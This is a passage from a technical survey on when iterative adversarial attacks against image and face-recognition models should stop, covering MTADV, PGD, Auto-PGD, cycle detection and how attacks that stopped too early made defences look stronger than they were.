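An attacker who doesn't know what margin to require can run the optimisation until it stops making progress. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in their MTADV attack, described in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*. The models they attack turn each face into a list of 512 numbers and accept two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. For a single target, the loss is that distance.

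After each update, MTADV subtracts the new loss from the previous one, so a positive difference means progress, and it keeps the last five differences. The loop ends under any of these conditions:

- It has run 1,000 iterations.
- All of the last five differences are at most 0.0001 in absolute value.
- At least two of the last five differences are zero or negative.

The small-change rule detects convergence, and the no-progress rule is meant for a loss that has begun to oscillate around a value. Suppose the loss runs 2.0, 1.4, 1.1, 1.12, 1.05, 1.06, and the attacker has set the small-change threshold at 0.05 instead of 0.0001.

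| Update | Loss | Difference | Differences of zero or less so far | Differences larger than 0.05 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | | | |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.12 | −0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.06 | −0.01 | 2 | 3 |

The no-progress rule ends the run at update 5, because the loss has now risen twice. The small-change rule doesn't apply, since three of the five differences are above 0.05. That rule could not end the run before update 9, when the drop of 0.07 at update 4 leaves the window. The attack returns the last image, with a loss of 1.06, even though the previous image had a lower loss of 1.05.

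This run had probably not finished. The two rises add up to 0.03, while the drop between them was 0.07, so the loss was still falling overall. MTADV moves pixels by a fixed step size, and near a minimum such steps can jump back and forth across it. Two rises may therefore mean only that the step is now too large, in which case a smaller one could reduce the loss further.

The no-progress rule also depends on the loss being free of noise. That is reasonable for one image and one model, but the rule would be useless for a patch trained on fresh photographs and positions at every step. If six successive measurements differ only by chance, there is a 92% probability that at least two of the five changes between them are increases.

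When the loss has no noise, waiting for it to level off can produce a much more robust result than stopping at success. *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same rules in an attack called SGADV, and compared it with older attacks on FaceNet, a published face-recognition model with a distance threshold of 0.297. All four attacks in the table always succeeded against the photograph used in the optimisation. The third column shows how often the result also matched other photographs of the same person. SSIM measures similarity to the unaltered image, with 1 for identical images.

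| Attack | Average final distance | Matches other photographs | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.294 | 11.7% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.297 | 10.7% | 0.999 | 194 |
| PGD, 40 iterations | 0.283 | 17.3% | 0.867 | 0.7 |
| SGADV | 0.003 | 98.7% | 0.855 | 2.9 |

The least visible change was also the least robust. The gap between PGD and SGADV comes from the choice of loss as well as the number of iterations. The loss used for PGD in this test drops to zero as soon as the distance falls below the threshold, which leaves no gradient to follow, so running PGD for 1,000 iterations would not have brought it much closer to the target.

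The 2021 paper estimated that an example right at the threshold should still match about half of the other photographs, but this was far too high. A geometric argument in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper fits the results better. In it, the distance left by the attack and the distance between two photographs of the same person are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the total distance is the hypotenuse. With PGD's average distance of 0.283, the photographs can differ by only about 0.09 before the total exceeds the threshold of 0.297. With SGADV's distance of 0.003, they can differ by almost the full 0.297.

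A flat loss can be a poor sign that an attack has finished. Rao and colleagues' patch attack appeared to have converged by 50 iterations but was far stronger by 1,000. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that the internal activations of a ResNet-18 classifier barely change between iterations after the first few. This suggests that later iterations are largely redundant, although small changes can add up.

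The usual loss based on the target's probability also flattens long before the margin stops growing. If only two labels matter, the remaining loss is below 0.0001 once the target leads by 9.2 logits. No later improvement can exceed MTADV's threshold, so the small-change rule would end the run within five more updates. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment with digits, transfer kept improving up to a lead of 20 logits.

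The loss can also level off before an attack has succeeded. On distilled networks the logits are so large that the probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, an older optimisation method that stops when it can make no further progress, stopped on such networks without finding an adversarial example. L-BFGS no longer failed when they replaced the probability-based loss with one computed from logits.

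## Projected gradient descent: halving the step and detecting cycles

A levelled-off loss can mean either that the image is as bad for the model as the perturbation budget allows, or that the step is too large and the image is jumping back and forth over a better point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) often ends up jumping like this when it uses signed steps of a fixed size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with Auto-PGD, which halves the step when progress slows. Doldo and colleagues kept the step fixed and used the jumping as a signal to stop.

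### Why fixed steps stall

Suppose that an attacker may change each of two pixels by at most 2 brightness levels in either direction, and that every step moves a pixel by 1 level. Call the changes a and b, and let the loss that the attacker wants to raise be

10 − (a − 3)² − (b − 0.5)²

The loss would be highest at a = 3 and b = 0.5, but a can't go above 2. The best allowed point is therefore a = 2 and b = 0.5, where the loss is 9.

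| Iteration | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 8.75 |

From iteration 2 onwards, every step moves a to 3 and projection returns it to 2. b alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because the gradient points up at 0 and down at 1, and a signed step has the same length however small the gradient is. If the model makes a mistake only where the loss is above 8.9, this attack will never find the adversarial example half a level away.

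A smaller step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the best value of b were 0.3, a step of 0.5 would leave b alternating between 0 and 0.5. A very small step makes the optimisation slow. With a step of a hundredth of epsilon, a pixel takes 100 iterations to reach the edge of its range.

The loss curve is little help in distinguishing a stalled attack from a finished one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small classifiers of clothing images, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The loss levelled off before the last step. The average curves also looked similar for models with substantially different robust accuracy, so a flat curve is a poor guide to how many images the attack has fooled.

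### How Auto-PGD divides its budget

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that testers could run it on any model without tuning the attack. The tester chooses only the number of iterations, and the algorithm sets the step size as it runs.

The first step is twice epsilon (16 levels when epsilon is 8), which is enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Large steps let the attack explore the whole allowed set before it concentrates on one part.

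At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm either halves the step or keeps it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 iterations therefore has checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the step were halved at every checkpoint, it would fall from 16 levels to 0.125 by iteration 93.

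Either of two conditions is enough to halve the step:

- **Too few rises.** Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval of a 100-iteration run, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- **No new best.** The highest loss found so far has not increased since the last checkpoint, and the algorithm did not halve the step at that checkpoint.

The condition on rises catches the two-pixel attack above, where the loss stays at 8.75. It would also catch any attack that alternates between a higher and a lower loss, since at most about half of those steps are rises. But it can miss a longer cycle, such as four small rises followed by one large drop back to the start, where 80% of the steps raise the loss but the best loss doesn't improve. The condition on the best loss catches that case. It doesn't apply right after a halving, so the new step size gets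 at least one interval to find a higher loss, provided that enough of its steps raise the loss.

When the algorithm halves the step, it also goes back to the point with the highest loss so far. A short step searches only a small area, so the search should start from the best point found. In the two-pixel example, after the step is halved to 0.5 at the point (2, 0), the next iteration moves b to 0.5 and the attack reaches the best allowed point. At the end of the run, Auto-PGD returns the best point it found, which may not be the last.

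The update also has momentum, meaning that part of the previous move carries over into the next one. Write x_k for the image at iteration k and η for the step size. The algorithm first computes an ordinary PGD step,

z = project(x_k + η · sign(∇L))

and then mixes it with the previous move:

x_{k+1} = project(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}))

If a pixel has just moved up by 1 level and the gradient now points down, the pixel moves by 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5 instead of −1. This reduces the jumping, which matters most early on, when the steps are very large.

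Auto-PGD has no test for convergence. It runs for the number of iterations the tester chose, and that number affects the whole run because the checkpoints are set as percentages of it. In a run of 1,000 iterations the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so at iteration 100 the attack is still taking full-sized steps. Stopping it there would not give the same result as a run planned for 100 iterations. Croce and Hein found that with a larger budget the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. A tester therefore can't judge a long run by its first few iterations, but can still stop early on an image that already fools the model.

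### The comparison with PGD in 2020

Croce and Hein first compared PGD with Auto-PGD on four classifiers trained to resist attack, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, from twice epsilon to a hundredth of it, and gave Auto-PGD budgets of between 25 and 1,000 iterations. PGD's loss soon levelled off at lower values than Auto-PGD reached. Robust accuracy was also lower under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD for every budget, and lower than under PGD with momentum in almost every case.

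They then tested 43 published models, giving each attack 100 iterations and five random starts. They ran PGD with three step sizes (a tenth of epsilon, a quarter of it and twice epsilon), each with and without momentum. They repeated the test with three losses. Cross-entropy is the usual true-label loss. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the highest wrong-label logit minus the true-label logit. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced, divides that difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.

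| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Lower figures mean a stronger attack. Auto-PGD was the strongest attack on most models, but its average lead was only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points over the fixed-step version that was most often the best.

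The main benefit is that the tester doesn't have to guess the step size. On one of the CIFAR-10 models, plain PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 67.4% with the smallest step and 57.3% with the largest. Auto-PGD gave 62.0%, making it a stronger attack than PGD with the worst step size but weaker than PGD with the best. Auto-PGD lost mostly on models like this one, where a step of twice epsilon worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the gradients uninformative, so that very large steps succeed by acting as a kind of random search.

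### Stopping at a repeated point

Doldo and colleagues left the step size alone and asked when a fixed-step run can safely end. Their algorithm starts from the unaltered image and an empty record of past changes. In each iteration it does the following:

1. Take a signed step and project the change back into the allowed set.
2. Run the model on the altered image. If the label is wrong, stop and report success.
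3. Look for the change in the record. If it is there, stop and report failure.
4. Otherwise, add the change to the record and continue, unless the budget has run out.

With a fixed step and no momentum, the current image alone determines the next one, so a repeated image proves that the rest of the run would fail. If the image at iteration 90 is the same as at iteration 88, iteration 91 will repeat iteration 89, and the attack will keep cycling through images it has already tested, none of which fooled the model. The same is true of a cycle of any length.

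Such an attack must eventually repeat itself because it can reach only a finite number of points. If each pixel value starts unchanged and moves by a quarter of epsilon at each step, its total change can be any of nine amounts from −ε to +ε, plus a few more where clipping to valid brightness intervenes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the number of combinations is far too large to give a useful limit on the running time. The algorithm is useful only because attacks often repeat much sooner.

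Doldo and colleagues found the cycles only on the boundary of the allowed set. In one length-two cycle on a CIFAR-10 model, they measured the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients, which is 1 if all the signs agree and −1 if they are all opposite. It settled at about 0.7, which implies that about 15% of the pixel values were changing direction at every step. The other 85% must have been held at the edge of their range, because values pushed in the same direction at every step would otherwise keep moving and never return to where they were. In the two-pixel example, likewise, one pixel is stuck and the other alternates. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR images than on the larger ImageNet photographs.

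Storing every past image would take a lot of memory, so the algorithm instead stores a hash, a short number computed from the change to the image. The simplest version copies all the pixel values from the graphics processor to the main processor, which is slow. The faster version multiplies the change by a fixed list of random numbers, adds up the products, and copies and hashes only that sum. Two different changes could in principle produce the same hash, which would end the run too soon. This would matter only if PGD would otherwise have fooled the model on that image later in the run.

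### What cycle detection saved

Doldo and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attack. They used a step size of epsilon/4 and at most 1,000 iterations per image. On every model, robust accuracy was the same to two decimal places with and without cycle detection.

| Model | Images | Robust accuracy | Iterations without detection | Iterations with detection | Saving | Median iterations when the attack failed |
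|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 90.8% | 82 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.27% | 29.4 million | 2.6 million | 91.0% | 79 |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 42.70% | 21.4 million | 2.2 million | 89.9% | 88 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% | 578 |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 67.52% | 33.8 million | 2.8 million | 91.8% | 72 |
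| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.53 million | 4.45 million | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 3.90 million | 0.17 million | 95.6% | 37 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.83 million | 0.18 million | 96.2% | 34 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 40.22% | 4.05 million | 3.98 million | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.21 million | 3.37 million | 45.8% | 442 |
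| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 5.92 million | 0.27 million | 95.4% | 40 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 million | 0.22 million | 96.4% | 33 |

Nearly all the computation goes into images on which the attack fails. Successful attacks took a median of three iterations on eleven of the twelve models and two on the twelfth. The mean was higher, at up to eight iterations, because a few images took much longer.

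The table understates the saving over standard software because, as the iteration counts show, its baseline already stopped at the first success. The PGD routines in the common libraries don't do this. ConvNeXt-L classified about 38,700 of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs correctly, so a library routine that always ran 1,000 iterations per photograph would need about 38.7 million in total. With both checks, the attack needed 2.7 million, or 93% fewer.

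On the two CIFAR-100 models with savings under 2%, most failed attacks ran to the cap without repeating a point. Both models come from the same earlier paper, but it is unclear why they behave differently from the others. Computing the hashes made the test up to 2% slower on these models. On Carmon2019, running time fell by 35%, compared with 46% for iterations.

A tester could also save time by lowering the cap, which would have changed the measured robust accuracy of these models very little. Doldo and colleagues ran the same attack with a cap of 500 on the seven CIFAR models. Raising the cap to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on Improving_edm, 0.08 on Improving_trades and 0.01 on Carmon2019, and did not change it on the other four. The largest change is nine images out of 10,000. But the tester knows this only after running the longer attack. With cycle detection,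 the tester can set a high cap without running every image to that cap, and continuing a run that ended at a repeated point would certainly have found nothing more.

Cycle detection can also make an attack stronger without raising the iteration limit. When the image returns to a point it has already visited, the attacker can jump to a new random start and use the remaining iterations from there. With 500 iterations per image, this lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.34 points, but it used most of the iterations that stopping at the cycle would have saved. On the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12, failed attacks took 2.9 million iterations with the jumps and 0.26 million without them.

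### Does plain PGD beat Auto-PGD?

Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD with a fixed step is often stronger than Auto-PGD. They gave each method up to 500 iterations per image, and Auto-PGD divided its iterations among five random starts. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Model | Images | Auto-PGD | PGD with cycle detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% |
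| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% |

PGD did better on five of the seven models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. These gaps are far larger than any average difference in the 2020 results, and in the opposite direction.

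The comparison covers only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD. Doldo and colleagues left out the DLR version because they had seen only marginal differences between the two. But the difference is large on some models. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2020 tests had a robust accuracy of 89.5% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% against Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether PGD beats Auto-PGD in general.

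But the choice of loss doesn't explain the large gaps. Croce and Hein tested Carmon2019 with the same loss, epsilon and five starts of 100 iterations, and Auto-PGD gave 61.47%, whereas Doldo and colleagues got 69.35%. The results for plain PGD with a step of a quarter of epsilon were almost the same in both papers, at 61.86% and 62.02%. Something therefore seems to have gone wrong with Auto-PGD in the 2025 test, perhaps in the software or its settings, although Doldo and colleagues say they used the original implementation. This is direct evidence for only one of the four models, but it makes the other three large gaps doubtful too.

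Later tests mostly support the 2020 result. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD with Auto-PGD on 24 combinations of two network designs, three image collections and four kinds of defensive training. PGD ran for 500 iterations with a step of a quarter of epsilon, and Auto-PGD ran from ten starts of 50 iterations each. Auto-PGD had the higher success rate in every combination, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the gap was less than 1 point in all but one. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD succeeded where Auto-PGD failed on fewer than 0.03% of images, while the reverse happened on 0.73%.

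In a larger comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. Each attack's score compares the size of the change it needs with the smallest that any tested attack found, and an attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change to each pixel, Auto-PGD scored 98.5% and PGD 93.6% when the attacks processed one image at a time. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' method, which is PGD without a random start, scored 98%, compared with 97% for ordinary, untargeted Auto-PGD and 99.2% for a version of Auto-PGD that aims at several wrong labels in turn.

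The same benchmark shows how easily a test of Auto-PGD can go wrong. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39% using the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97% using DLR. In a CIFAR-10 test that limited the sum of all pixel changes, a third library's version scored 26% instead of 91% because its default of five random starts used up the computation limit too early. Cinà and colleagues did not examine the software behind the 2025 results, but these cases make a problem with the settings plausible.

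Auto-PGD can also look weak when a small iteration budget is split among several starts. Liu and colleagues found it clearly inadequate with 20 iterations or fewer in total, which they divided among five starts, leaving at most four for each. Auto-PGD begins with very large steps and needs more than four iterations to shorten them.

Doldo and colleagues fairly object that the original 2020 comparison ran PGD for a fixed 100 iterations from each start, even if the image was already cycling, when the wasted iterations could have been used for new starts. But in their own test, random jumps gained at most 0.34 points over a single start, and the 2020 PGD runs already had five starts. A fairer comparison would probably narrow Auto-PGD's lead but not reverse it.

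Auto-PGD seems slightly stronger on most models, usually by about a point, but PGD with cycle detection often takes much less computation. On the CIFAR-100 version of XCiT-L12, PGD with cycle detection used 160,000 iterations on the images where it failed to fool the model, compared with 1.9 million for Auto-PGD, and ended less than half a point behind. Doldo and colleagues recommend running the faster attack first and using slower ones only on the images that survive, which is good advice whichever of the two is stronger.

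The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the loss ranks two altered versions of a photograph the wrong way round. In the first, the true label has a probability of 30% and its strongest rival 20%, so the model is still right, with a loss of 1.20. In the second, the true label has 35% and the rival 57%, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 1.06. An attack that compares them by loss alone would choose the first, although only the second fools the model. Auto-PGD uses the loss both to measure its progress and to choose the point it returns to, so it can end up searching in the wrong area.

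SDM keeps a fixed step but changes the loss in stages. It first lowers the probability of the true label, then tries to raise the strongest wrong label above it. In its developers' tests, its success rate was on average about 4 points higher than Auto-PGD's, several times Auto-PGD's gain over PGD.

### Where a repeated point proves nothing

The proof behind cycle detection assumes that the same image always leads to the same next image. A random start doesn't break this assumption, because the steps that follow it are still deterministic. Once an image repeats, continuing the run will produce no new images. Another start, step size or loss might still succeed, so a repeat doesn't show that the model is safe on that image. In the two-pixel example, the attack cycles half a level away from an adversarial example.

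The proof doesn't cover most patches because attackers train them with expectation over transformation (EoT), drawing new photographs and placements at every iteration. It would hold for a patch trained on a fixed set of photographs and placements if the attacker used the whole set at every step and moved the pixels by signed steps of a fixed size. But many patch attacks use Adam, whose next step also depends on past gradients.

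A repeated point doesn't prove that Auto-PGD is cycling either, because its next step also depends on momentum and a changing step size. An attacker could in principle compare everything that affects the next step, including the previous move and the current step size. If all of these matched an earlier iteration, that would show a cycle, as a repeated point does in plain PGD, at least until the next checkpoint. Such exact matches are likely to be rare. SDM changes its loss between stages, so a repeated point proves only that the current stage will produce nothing new.

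Some defences add randomness inside the model. To attack them, Croce and Hein averaged 20 computations of the gradient at each point, which makes the direction steadier but still not identical each time. Rounding can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the software adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next, a gradient very close to zero may change sign, and a signed step turns that tiny difference into a full step in the opposite direction.

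Where the proof holds, it also applies when the attacker wants the image with the largest margin rather than the first one that works. In that case the loop skips the success check and keeps the best image so far. Once a point repeats, no later iteration can improve on that image, because the run will only revisit images the attacker has already measured.

### Saving computation by layer

Cycle detection reduces the number of iterations, while *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reduces the computation in each iteration. A layer in a network takes the previous layer's output as its input. If that input has hardly changed since the last iteration, the layer's output will hardly have changed either, so the attack can reuse the old output.

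After the first five or so iterations, no layer's input changed by more than 1% from one to the next in a ResNet-18 trained to resist attack. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the change ranged from 0.7% to 10%, depending on the layer. The attacker sets a threshold, such as 2%, and any layer whose input changes by less than that reuses its stored output instead of recomputing it.

Reusing a layer's stored output would normally break backpropagation. The software treats the stored output as a constant that doesn't depend on the current image, so the gradient passing back through the layer becomes zero and the attack can't update the image. To avoid this, the method manually passes the gradient at the stored output back through the layer's weights, as if the layer had just computed that output.

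The mathematical argument for the method is that early stopping is one way of choosing which layers to compute at each iteration. Stopping after 10 of 20 iterations, for example, means computing every layer in the first 10 and none in the last 10. The best possible choice of layers must therefore be at least as good as the best early stop. But a network with 18 layers and 20 iterations has 2^360 possible choices, and the threshold is only a rule of thumb for picking one, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it will beat early stopping.

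On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the method fooled a ResNet-18 more often than ordinary PGD did with the same computation. The advantage was largest when the computation budget was small. The paper measures computation as the number of operations carried out in full, as a share of those in 20 complete iterations, rather than as running time. The real saving may be smaller, because reusing a layer still requires comparing its inputs and passing a gradient back.

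The method has two weaknesses. First, it compares each input with the one from the previous iteration, not with the one that produced the stored output. With a threshold of 2%, ten successive changes of 1.9% in the same direction could add up to almost 20% without the layer computing a new output. Second, gradients change much more than inputs do. Near the end of a ten-step attack, the gradient at the last layer still changed by 74% between iterations in the ordinary ResNet-18 and by 20% in the resistant one. These measurements support the paper's claim that inputs quickly become very similar, but not its claim that gradients do too.

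Attacks that need less computation are also useful for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. According to the paper's text, the method nearly matched standard training with under 30% of the computation, but the detailed results for CIFAR-10 are less favourable. Some versions in the table keep the threshold fixed, while others start it at 10% and lower it during training at a rate set by the parameter λ.

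| Training | Computation | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Constant threshold of 2.5% | 45% | 80.52% | 48.78% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 1 | 28% | 85.25% | 43.66% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 2 | 44% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 3 | 56% | 81.09% | 48.88% |

The version that used 28% of the computation lost 5 points of robust accuracy. Matching the standard result took about 45% of the computation.

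An attacker can't simply add cycle detection to this method to save even more, because the next step depends on the stored outputs as well as the current image. The image could return to an earlier point and then take a different path.

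## Attacks that stopped too soon and made defences look strong

If an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test images, the other 60 may still have adversarial examples that the attack missed with its particular step size and number of iterations. The measured robust accuracy of 60% is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defence's developers have to show that no attack can succeed.

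Developers usually test their own defences, and an attack that stops too soon gives them the result they hope for. Adversarial logit pairing trains a model to give similar logits for a photograph and an altered copy. In 2018, its developers reported that an ImageNet classifier trained this way still recognised 27.9% of images under targeted attack. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the published test on the published model and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. With their own version of PGD and up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images.

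The developers replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released, so the two figures describe different networks. The results at 20 and 100 steps do come from the same network. The attack needed more steps against this model than against an ordinary one but eventually succeeded, so the training had slowed the attack without making the model robust.

### How many iterations to run

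*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends two checks for convergence. The first is to plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, on at least a few images, and see whether the curve levels off. The second is to double the number of iterations and confirm that the attack doesn't succeed more often. Both checks use success rather than loss, which can keep rising on images that already fool the model.

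An attack needs more iterations when epsilon is larger or the step size is smaller. With an epsilon of 8 brightness levels and steps of 1 level, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. A pixel can reach the edge of its range in 8 such steps, so the attack spends most of its iterations correcting the direction. There are exceptions, including one defence that took a million iterations to attack.

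Carlini and colleagues justify long attack runs by arguing that hardly any real attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A defence that holds for 100 steps but fails at 1,000 therefore offers almost no protection, and stopping a test at 100 steps saves only computing time.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) gives figures for trying the doubling test. The figures come from a CIFAR-10 model trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

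| PGD steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Increasing the attack from 20 to 40 steps lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, so 20 steps were too few. Going from 400 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.6. A tester who stopped at 20 would have overstated robust accuracy by almost 9 points, although the paper concludes that extra steps make little difference.

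Even the 41% figure may be too high. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that logit squeezing distorts the loss surface, which makes adversarial examples hard to find without making the model robust. It recommends many random starts and a systematic search over PGD's settings. Running more steps from the same start with the same step size can't replace either.

The problem continued after the advice was published. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) again reminded testers to check convergence, and warned that the number of iterations needed depends on the defence as well as the attack. According to Pintor and colleagues, 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines were less robust than claimed.

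### Six ways for an attack to fail

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues turned much of this advice into automatic checks. They start from a general attack that lowers a loss:

1. Choose a starting point, such as the original image or a slightly altered copy.
2. If the target model has no usable gradients, choose a surrogate.
3. Compute the gradient and take a step.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set.
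5. After n rounds of steps 3 and 4, return the best point found, meaning the one that fools the target with the lowest loss.

They then list six things that can go wrong, with a check and a remedy for each.

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the derivative of that part with an approximation |
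| The loss is noisy | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image by at least 10% on average | Average over random changes, as in EoT |
| The software returns the wrong point | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| The attack has not converged | The lowest loss was still falling at the end | Use more iterations or a larger step |
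| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Before the main attack, the tester uses a few images to check for missing gradients and noise, since either would make a full run pointless. The tester does the other checks after the attack. Passing all six doesn't prove that a defence is strong, because a different attack might still break it.

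### A loss that was still falling

The convergence check looks back over the last k iterations. Write L̂(i) for the lowest loss found up to iteration i in a run of n iterations. The indicator is

D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − k)| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

L̂, the lowest loss so far, can only fall or stay the same, so the denominator is the total improvement during the run. D is the share of that improvement that came in the last k iterations. Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and treat a run as unfinished if D is at least 1%. Suppose the lowest loss is 5.0 at the start, 1.2 at iteration 40 and 1.0 at iteration 50. Then D is 0.2 divided by 4.0, or 5%, and the attack should continue. Because D uses the lowest loss so far, an attack whose loss goes up and down without reaching a new low doesn't count as unfinished.

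The fixed window of 10 iterations works poorly for very short and very long runs. In a run of 10 iterations, it covers the whole run, so D is 100% if the loss has fallen at all, even if it was flat from iteration 3 onwards. In a run of 2,000 iterations, a loss that falls at a constant rate gives a D of 0.5% and passes, although it shows no sign of levelling off. With a window covering the last tenth of the run, D would be 10% and the run would fail.

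The clearest example of an attack that stopped too soon is the original test of ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. The attack took 10 PGD steps of 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with an epsilon of 0.031. Even a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step could change by only 0.030, so the attack had no steps to spare for correcting its direction. When Pintor and colleagues increased the number of steps to 100, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

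### Successes that the software discarded

The PGD routines in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, in the versions that Pintor and colleagues examined, returned the last point instead of the best. An image could fool the model at iteration 30, drift back across the decision boundary by iteration 50 and count as robust. This is common when the loss is noisy but unlikely when it falls smoothly.

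The k-winners-take-all defence has such a loss. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change to the image can change the result abruptly. The original attack left robust accuracy at 67%, but it had found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the images. Returning the best point it had found would have lowered robust accuracy to about 44% with no extra iterations.

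On a defence that randomly transforms each input, the attack found inputs that fooled the model for 33% of images but discarded them. That is about as many images as the 32% that the test counted as robust. A randomised model may have given the wrong answer only once, by chance, so the tester should run it several more times on the input that the attack returns.

Testers can fix the problem without changing the attack's code by putting a wrapper around the model that records every image the attack tries and keeps the best one, as Cinà and colleagues do in their benchmark. If the model isn't random, testers can also stop the attack at its first success, because the last image is then the successful one.

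AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's widely used set of four attacks, had a related flaw. If it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. This is harmless in a white-box test, but in a transfer test it discards an altered image that might have fooled the target.

### Seven defences before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks and ran them again.

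| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss, last point returned | 67% | 9% |
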